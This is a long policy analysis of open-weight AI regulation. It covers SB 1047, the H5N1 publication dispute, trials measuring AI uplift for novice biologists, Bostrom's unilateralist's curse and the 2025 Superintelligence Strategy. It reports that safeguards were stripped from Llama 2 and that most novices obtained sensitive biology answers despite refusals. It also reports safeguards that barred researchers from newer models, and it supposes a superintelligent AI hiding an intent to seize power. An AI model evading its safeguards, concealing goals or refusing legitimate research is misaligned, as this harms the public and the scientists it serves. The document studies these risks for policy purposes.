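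The bill passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly by 49 to 15 in late August. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Elon Musk supported it, while the San Francisco congresswoman Nancy Pelosi warned that it would harm innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. OpenAI also opposed it, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. OpenAI sold closed models, so the opposition was not limited to defenders of open weights.

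The bill's effect on open weights was harder to judge. Programmers feared that it would require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which is impossible once the weights are published. The committee answered that developers would only have to be able to shut down models they controlled. The campaign site *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* also said that developers could publish the weights of any covered model once they had tested it and made a reasonable judgement about its safety.

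These answers dealt with the shutdown rule but left a more serious difficulty. Developers had to explain how their tests allowed for later changes to a model, including the removal of its safeguards. Under the June version, they also had to guard against critical harm from altered copies, unless the alteration had used a very large amount of computing. The $200 spent on altering Llama 2 would have been far below that limit. A company publishing a dangerous model could therefore hardly have relied on trained refusals, and would have had to show that the model was acceptably safe without them. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that duties covering what others do with a model are hard, if not impossible, for open developers to meet, but for anyone worried about irreversible release, that difficulty was a reason to impose them.

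Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring where a company used a model and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. He wanted rules based on evidence about actual risks, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention open weights.

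His criticism of the threshold had some merit. Seger and colleagues cited estimates that training a model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million that year and could in theory be done for $450,000 by September 2022. At that rate, an ability that cost $100 million to produce when the bill passed would cost about $10 million two or three years later. A state agency could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the cost threshold. Still, this is an argument for a wider law or a better threshold, and the veto left California with neither. In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener replied that voluntary promises by AI companies "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Federal bills to regulate frontier models were still proposals in December 2026.

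### Small risks that add up

Judging each model only by the risk it adds can let the total risk grow, as with GPT-2's staged release. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also raised this problem. Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises the chance of a serious attack by no more than 5% over the models already available. After twenty such releases, the chance could be 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times the original, even though every developer passed the test. Closed models can also contribute, because each new one that users can trick into helping makes the next open release seem to add less risk.

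NTIA's version of the test is open to this objection because it compared new open models with those already released. Its officials saw part of the danger and warned that the existence of unsafe models did not make it wise to release another. SB 1047 largely avoided the problem. It excused harm from information that an ordinary person could find from sources other than frontier models, so a developer could not have defended a release by arguing that a rival's frontier model already provided the same information.

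A fixed baseline of this kind has its own drawback, because the last developer in a long line might have to withhold a model that adds almost nothing to a danger that others created. Total risk also may not rise with every release if defences improve in the meantime. Marginal risk is a good measure of what one company's decision changes, but a government setting a rule for every company has to consider the combined effect of all their decisions.

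The result depends on which version of the model is tested, as well as on the baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, proposes judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous abilities that a skilled and well-funded user could draw out of it. Before release, the developer would try to remove the model's safeguards and train it for harmful tasks, then test what it could do. Testing the model as released shows only the least that an attacker could get from it.

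Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of the original developer. Ordinary users can't alter a model, but they still matter because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for them. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. They would keep the comparison with existing tools and add a periodic review of whether successive releases have together increased the risk.

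This addresses the findings on Llama better than a test of refusals could. It is also demanding, because a developer will underestimate the danger if it puts less effort into the attack than a real adversary would. The framework is voluntary and was written partly by employees of a company with an interest in continuing to publish weights.

### Meta after Llama 3

Meta published the weights of its next models, Llama 4, in 2025, but they fell short of expectations. Writing that July, Özcan and colleagues instead credited the Chinese company DeepSeek with closing much of the gap to the best closed models. By then Meta had its own safety framework, but it had not published an assessment of its newest open models against it, and the framework did not commit the company to doing so. In September 2026 *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* still listed Meta, along with Nvidia and Hugging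 Face, among the companies that favour open weights. That broad description leaves open whether Meta would publish its strongest models. Zuckerberg made a statement on the subject in July 2026, when the industry split over it. The availability of strong open-weight models no longer depends on Meta, because DeepSeek, Z.AI and others publish them too.

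## Biological weapons: the precedent from virus research and the trials with AI models

When the US government decided in July 2024 not to restrict open model weights, its officials thought that no AI model helped would-be makers of biological weapons more than the internet did. That judgement mattered because biology is the strongest example for supporters of restriction. A contagious agent could kill people far from where an attacker released it, and nobody could undo the release. Vaccine researchers need much of the knowledge that an attacker would, so a government cannot simply outlaw it. Biologists argued over whether to withhold dangerous findings years before AI developers did.

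### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had altered H5N1, a strain of bird flu, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. This caused alarm because H5N1, though it did not pass from person to person, had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

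US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts, what the journals *Science* and *Nature* should do with the two papers. In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, unanimously recommended that the journals publish the results without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. The board did not want to keep the details from scientists with a legitimate need for them. Even so, *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes the request as unprecedented in scientific research.

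The board reversed itself within four months. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka supplied more data and revised their papers. At the end of March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and, by 12 votes to 6, to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications.

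NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority now thought that neither altered virus was both highly virulent and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not soon enable an attack. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help health agencies recognise dangerous strains, and that withholding them could lead other countries to stop cooperating with the United States. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's revised paper would directly enable misuse, and that health agencies were unlikely to get the full benefit of the data soon.

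There was also no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job, board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths*. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* lists US and Dutch export rules among the obstacles. Richard Ebright, a biologist who thought the research should never have received funding, expected the withheld parts to leak. "Information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

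People who favoured openness could take this outcome as evidence that the board's first alarm was unjustified once the data were examined more closely, while people who favoured limits concluded that a review after the experiments comes too late. From 2013, US health officials reviewed proposals for such work on H5N1 before funding them, and approved only work on viruses that could also arise in nature. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the government suspended funding for a wider group of experiments until it had a new policy. Epstein points out that the 2024 policy still covered only government-funded research.

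Unlike the board, the developer of a closed AI model can answer a vetted virologist in detail, refuse a stranger who asks the same question, and keep a record of both exchanges. Published weights are more like a published paper, because nobody can control who gets access.

### Information hazards and the unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, who later analyzed openness in AI, had just named this kind of problem. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A summary of his categories, *types of information hazards*, distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is dangerous even without the details. Attention hazards arise when pointing to something already known makes people more likely to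 use it.

The board first planned to treat the bird-flu papers as a data hazard, making public that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals but withholding the method. But the publicity had already drawn attention to the idea. An AI model makes it harder to separate safe information from dangerous information, because it can collect scattered public facts and explain them to someone who would not have known what to look for. A censor who checked each paper separately could miss the danger of combining them.

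*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers who should decide when any one of several parties could take a step that affects everyone, such as releasing hazardous information. Even if all the parties want only the common good, the information will be released more often than it should be if each acts on its own judgement, because only one of them has to underestimate the danger.

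If ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous release to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that at least one goes ahead with the release is therefore about 40%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

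Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a "principle of conformity", under which each party gives weight to the group's judgement as well as its own. If the ten laboratories followed a majority vote, at least six would have to be wrong, a chance of about three in a million. Real laboratories read the same papers and run the same tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the risk would be 5% under either rule. Giving every laboratory a veto would cause the opposite problem. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe release to be dangerous, the chance that at least one would block it would again be 40%.

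The principle also lacks clear support from history, as Bostrom and his co-authors concede in a passage quoted in a reply called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Still, the curse describes open-weight AI well. Several companies now publish strong models, and if one of them misjudges a model's dangers and releases it, the others' restraint will not stop anyone from getting it.

### Early trials and a test for virologists

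The calculation does not show whether AI models are dangerous. The first two sizeable tests of this, both in January 2024, used planning exercises rather than laboratory work. At the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 36 people work in small teams on plans for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. The plans made with AI were not significantly better. Refusals by the models hampered some teams, so the result may understate what the models could do.

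OpenAI avoided that problem by giving participants a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and again limited some of them to the internet. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. The experts gained more, which counts against the assumption that AI mainly helps beginners.

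Models then improved quickly. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) consists of questions by expert virologists about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took it, even though they answered questions in their own specialities. Companies could no longer offer the reassurance that experts did better than their models. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

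In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, its name for stricter protection against misuse and theft. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that one factor in this decision was Anthropic's own trials, in which the model notably improved novices' performance on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. It also notes that earlier trials of this kind had very small samples, such as eight to ten people. Anthropic added the protections because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. Bengio and colleagues found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 for the same reason.

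Zhang, Knight and their colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, ran a larger trial. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with no lab work and up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests also had scores from experts who had only the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

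### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' filters for dangerous biology were switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

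The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: the researchers' assumption when planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core tasks: forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core tasks: result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks: result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

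AI therefore made no significant difference to the main result. It may have helped with growing cells, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with AI got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 recorded steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62.

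So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with these success rates would have detected it only about 36% of the time, rising to 73% if AI had tripled them. The trial is better at ruling out very large effects, and a fivefold improvement is unlikely for the models of mid-2025. Forecasters polled for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold improvement in some future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

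Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Those with AI had a lower opinion of it by the end than in the second week, while those without it increasingly believed that it would have helped them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

### What the result can show about later models

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. If so, a better chatbot would change little. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice, in which case better models could make a large difference.

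Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested these explanations for SecureBio and RAND by reading the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on one task that began with a choice of materials, which people could make entirely at a computer. Of the 60 participants with AI who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many had also requested wrong items, and then used those. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of these succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore about 41%, rather than the 21% obtained by counting all 56 as having chosen correctly.

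The 29 may also have been the more careful participants, so good advice might not have brought the others up to 41%. But the reanalysis shows that lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they answer badly worded questions better. The researchers think a new trial could find a larger effect.

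The trial is good evidence that test scores can overstate how much a model helps a beginner, and that experts had expected too much of the models of the time. It cannot show that current models are harmless. It also tested only beginners, whereas a trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Some of its other limits make the danger look larger than it is. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, but an attacker would have to obtain everything and do the whole job.

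One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes running such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models during it. The author thinks that if misuse is unlikely, a company can reasonably release a closed model before the next trial's results are available, because it can tighten the safeguards later. This reasoning does not apply to open-weight models.

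### The companies' own judgements

Companies usually decide on a release within days or weeks, so they rely on quicker tests and on thresholds they set themselves. James Zhang's study of how developers assess possible attackers quotes Anthropic, which admitted in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added that it might soon be "difficult or impossible" to show clearly that a model fell short of the company's next threshold.

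Later that year Anthropic reported a planning trial with 33 biologists with doctorates. Those who could use its models averaged 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

Anthropic has a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic is judging its own product, and crossing a threshold would bring it extra costs.

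OpenAI faced a similar decision before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It found that the larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on questions about practical biology. Other developers' open-weight models did about as well. Zhang notes that OpenAI concluded the release could add new biological capabilities, but the company went ahead.

There is also some evidence from actual use. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research and Anthropic blocked them. Such research can have a legitimate purpose, so the cases don't prove that anyone was building a weapon. They show that a company monitoring a closed model can detect and block this kind of use, and that people with scientific training deserve as much attention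 as the novices in most trials.

### Whether attack outpaces defence

Amodei thinks attackers will have a strong advantage in biology. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he worried that a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

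If infections double every week, 100 cases become about 1.6 million in 14 weeks, so even a vaccine developed in three months would arrive late. Isolation and masks can slow an outbreak before there is a vaccine, but a government has to notice the outbreak first. In 2012, the dissenters on the bird-flu board warned that disease surveillance was poorly equipped to detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

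Amodei presented the imbalance as a worry and said that testing models before release should settle such questions. Tests can show how much a model helps an attacker, but not how fast a country can make and distribute vaccines, which depends on its factories, regulators and clinics. AI might shorten the search for a vaccine without doing much for these later stages. Supporters of open weights expect broad access to help defenders, but in biology they would have to explain how it speeds up the slowest parts of the response.

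Amodei's claim also assumes that an attacker can get as far as a working weapon. Several of the replies to him dispute this.

### Laboratory skill and the supply of materials

Critics have long argued that written instructions cannot replace practical skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio say they think this treats very different skills as one. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, and point out that 7,500 students, including teenagers, take part each year in a competition to engineer living things.

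Hong and colleagues' trial gives this position mixed support. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard. But very few participants, with or without AI, completed all three core tasks in eight weeks. Students in a competition also have teachers and teammates, whom a lone attacker would lack. Tacit skill therefore looks like a real barrier, though a patient person could lower it. AI may help most with diagnosing failures, which Jia and colleagues consider the hardest skill to learn.

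Another reply is to control materials instead of models. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen and has a good reason to want it. These checks work whether the customer used an open or a closed model, and they put little burden on people who never order DNA. A 2026 open letter, cited in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), supports making such screening and record-keeping mandatory. If screening is voluntary, an attacker can look for a supplier that does not check.

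Supporters of restriction can accept all this and still want limits on models. Suppose that screening stops 90% of would-be attackers and a closed model's safeguards independently stop 90%, so that 1% get past both. If the attackers can use an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards, 10% get through. If screening stopped 99.9%, losing the safeguards would raise the share only from 0.01% to 0.1%. These figures are invented, and the two defences might fail together if a model helped someone evade the screening. But they show that restricting models adds less protection when governments control materials well, and governments could improve those controls without taking an AI model away from anyone.

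### The cost to biologists

Safeguards can also hinder people who are trying to prevent disease. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) gives a small example. Its researchers were testing how well AI models could retrieve virus records from a public database, and they had to use Claude Sonnet 4 because Anthropic's biosafety restrictions ruled out its newer models. Without a specialised tool, Sonnet 4 was off by an average of about 45 records per request, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro was off by fewer than three. An error as large as Sonnet 4's could spoil a study of an outbreak.

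NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some companies' policies are slowing public access to AI agents that can operate specialised biological tools. Nobody has measured how much research such limits delay, so it is hard to weigh the delay against the attacks they might prevent.

The trial at Scale AI and SecureBio makes the trade-off look worse, because most of its novices got sensitive answers despite the safeguards of the time. A filter fails if it stops careful scientists but lets persistent amateurs through. METR's author expects early use of safeguards to help, since developers can find and correct false alarms before the safeguards become urgent. Companies can also give verified biologists fuller access, but they then have to decide who qualifies. A student, or a scientist in a country the company knows little about, may find it hard to prove that they do.

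### Waiting for a small attack

Scott Alexander's proposal to wait for a first serious incident covers biology too, although he finds biological attacks scarier than hacking. In Astral Codex Ten, he argued that AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. Biological terrorists have mostly been incompetent, and the median incident he found listed killed no one. The first sign of trouble might therefore be an attack that killed two people instead of one. He expects that governments, which dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly to them, would then ban the dangerous models.

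Alexander's argument is partly political. Open weights have many committed supporters, and he thinks people worried about AI would lose a fight with them now. He would rather the worried side state its prediction and save its influence for dangers that give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that would hide its intention to seize power until it was ready. He also thinks open weights are valuable enough to deserve a chance.

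A ban after the first attack could not recall models that people had already downloaded. On Alexander's assumptions this matters less than it seems, because those models would only have doubled an attacker's effectiveness, and the ban would stop their more dangerous successors. But to impose the ban, governments would have to recognise that AI had made the difference, which may be difficult if the attacker ran the model on a private computer and left no record with any company.

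Alexander himself raises what he considers the best counterargument, that biological attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that there might be no attempt between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. Going from twofold to a thousandfold takes about nine further doublings. If each took four months, the interval would last three years. With one attempt every five years on average, the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. If each doubling took two months, the chance would be about 26%. In both cases, the warning would probably not come.

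He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that computer attacks alone would alarm the public enough. With two attempts a year, the chance of a warning within the three years would be above 99%. But more frequent attempts also make it more likely that one succeeds on a large scale, and alarm over hacking might lead to limits on hacking tools that don't cover biology. The first attack would also have to be small to serve as a warning, and a contagious agent might infect a few people or a great many, depending on more than the attacker's skill.

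## The comparison with nuclear weapons and the 2025 "Superintelligence Strategy"

Alexander's plan lets models spread until someone uses one in an attack. People who want to act sooner often point to nuclear weapons, which governments have kept away from terrorists since 1945. Governments did this partly through non-proliferation, which means stopping a dangerous capability from spreading to new holders. Whether this can work for AI depends largely on whether AI has anything like enriched uranium, an ingredient that every builder needs, few can make, and inspectors can find.

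### If the bomb had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb, by contrast, needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would then have faced a dilemma. Few of his colleagues would stop publishing unless he told them why, but telling them would spread the secret. A government could ban physics research, but foreign scientists would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expected extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious to destroy many cities, and even his optimistic version ends in constant police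 surveillance.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely" unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he meant something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He blamed three features of the present world: states cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop small groups, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He called it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

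Bostrom thought that general protection against such inventions would require real-time worldwide surveillance. Narrower measures could give partial protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a synthesis machine. The developer of a closed AI model controls access in much the same way.

### How nuclear non-proliferation works

Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons are hard to make. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five states may keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to acquire them, and in return may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes under inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks their nuclear material, partly with seals and cameras that reveal tampering. Countries that export nuclear materials and technology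 coordinate their export rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Bostrom counted only nine nuclear-armed states 73 years after Hiroshima, and wrote that no terrorist group or other non-state actor is believed to have ever had a bomb. Nonproliferation efforts have worked less well against determined governments. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a weapon. Treaties are only part of the reason so few states have the bomb, because fissile material would be hard to make even without treaties.

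In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed a similar agency for AI in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They expected the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant AI dramatically more capable than human-level systems. The agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how developers deployed their systems. It could find such projects partly by tracking computing and energy use. Companies and open-source projects could build models well below the threshold without licences or audits.

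They also wrote that superintelligence would be hard to stop because the cost of building it falls each year. They did not discuss how the falling cost would affect a threshold measured in computing power.

### The three pillars of the 2025 strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) worked out the nuclear comparison in much more detail. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI. They wanted states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They also wanted states to strengthen their own economies and armed forces with AI. Non-proliferation was a separate part of the strategy, aimed at terrorists and small rogue states. They saw China as a possible partner in non-proliferation, since Washington and Moscow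 had cooperated on dangerous materials out of self-preservation.

Its first pillar, compute security, is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, cameras would watch between visits, and officials would verify the disposal of obsolete chips. Manufacturers could also add controls to the chips. A chip could measure signal delays from several landmarks to locate itself to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, and switch itself off if it was in the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues expected such features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

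The second pillar is protecting weights and research ideas. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that companies guard against terrorists and against employees who might leak a model out of conviction, but not try to keep out the best foreign intelligence services. Keeping them out could take years and would mean isolating researchers and excluding many foreign ones. According to the paper, at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. It argues that publishing a model could be far worse than letting a rival superpower steal it, because terrorists could download a published model and are much more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon.

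They therefore proposed an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. Enforcing the ban would require a reliable way to measure that ability, and the trial with 153 novices suggests that written tests are not enough.

The last pillar is safeguards on models that the public can use. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and check customers' identities so that a virologist could get fuller access than an anonymous user. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much knowledge about weapons is classified. The law would presume developers partly responsible if someone used their model to cause great harm, rather than require them to have licenses. No single safeguard has to be perfect, since an attacker must get through all of them. But most of them disappear once a developer publishes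 the weights, so this pillar depends on the second.

### Looking for AI's uranium

AI has several ingredients, and some are much easier to control than others.

| | Enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Model weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few states can make it | Few companies can make them | Scarce until someone publishes or steals them | Perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier |
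| Detectability | Inspectors can measure it | Large data centres are visible, small groups of chips are not | A file is easy to hide | Small experiments are almost impossible to find |
| Copying | Impossible | Takes a specialised factory | Almost free | Spreads through papers, job moves and rediscovery |
| Civilian use | Mainly power and research reactors | Throughout the economy | One model can serve both a biologist and an attacker | The same methods improve harmless and dangerous models |
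| Cost over time | A bomb still takes kilograms | Computing gets cheaper every year | Training an equally good model gets much cheaper | Free once published |

Chips are AI's closest counterpart to uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. A government that controls chips can therefore limit who builds the strongest models.

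It has much less control over know-how. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports a study of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knew of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier still need enough computing power for others to detect.

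Civilian use makes a treaty restricting model weights politically as well as practically difficult. The nuclear treaty offers countries peaceful technology in exchange for giving up the bomb. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the processors that AI needs. In other countries, open-weight models are one of the main ways to use capable AI without depending on a foreign service. A treaty that restricted weights would take this away, so it would have to offer something in return. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants an international body comparable to the IAEA that would help to check how people use chips while letting weights circulate widely.

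### Export controls on chips

Chip export controls are the closest thing in AI to controls on uranium. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Dario Amodei, one of the policy's strongest supporters, has a different main aim from Hendrycks and his co-authors. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he was most worried that an authoritarian government, above all China's, would build stronger models than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Misuse by terrorists was his second concern. He thought the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services, with its weights never published.

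Amodei argues that stronger models need more computing power and that China can make only a limited number of chips, so export controls should keep Chinese models behind American ones. He also expects the controls to reduce misuse indirectly, by making it harder to train models outside the reach of US law.

In response, critics point to R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek said R1 rivalled leading closed models at a fraction of the cost. Gomes takes this as evidence that export controls alone cannot prevent the development of highly capable models. But R1 doesn't show that chips no longer matter, because a company that gets more out of each chip would still benefit from having more of them, and richer competitors can copy the methods it publishes.

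A rough calculation suggests that chip controls would keep China behind the United States but would only briefly delay its reaching any particular capability. According to figures Gomes cites from the research group Epoch AI, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China has 15%, a ratio of five to one. Suppose that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result sixfold each year, and reach both countries equally. A developer with a fifth of the leader's computing could then match the leader's present model after ln 5 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 0.9 years, or about 11 months, though the leader would have advanced further by then. This calculation treats each country as one company and ignores distillation, which can shorten the delay.

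### Smuggling and enforcement in late 2026

Smuggling weakens even this effect. According to Gomes, by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five prosecutions over the alleged use of relabelled goods, legitimate-looking companies, and shipments through South-East Asia. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported that some chips had reached universities on a US blacklist.

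Some Chinese-owned companies in the United States have also leased or sold advanced chips to companies in South-East Asia, according to a CBS News investigation reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

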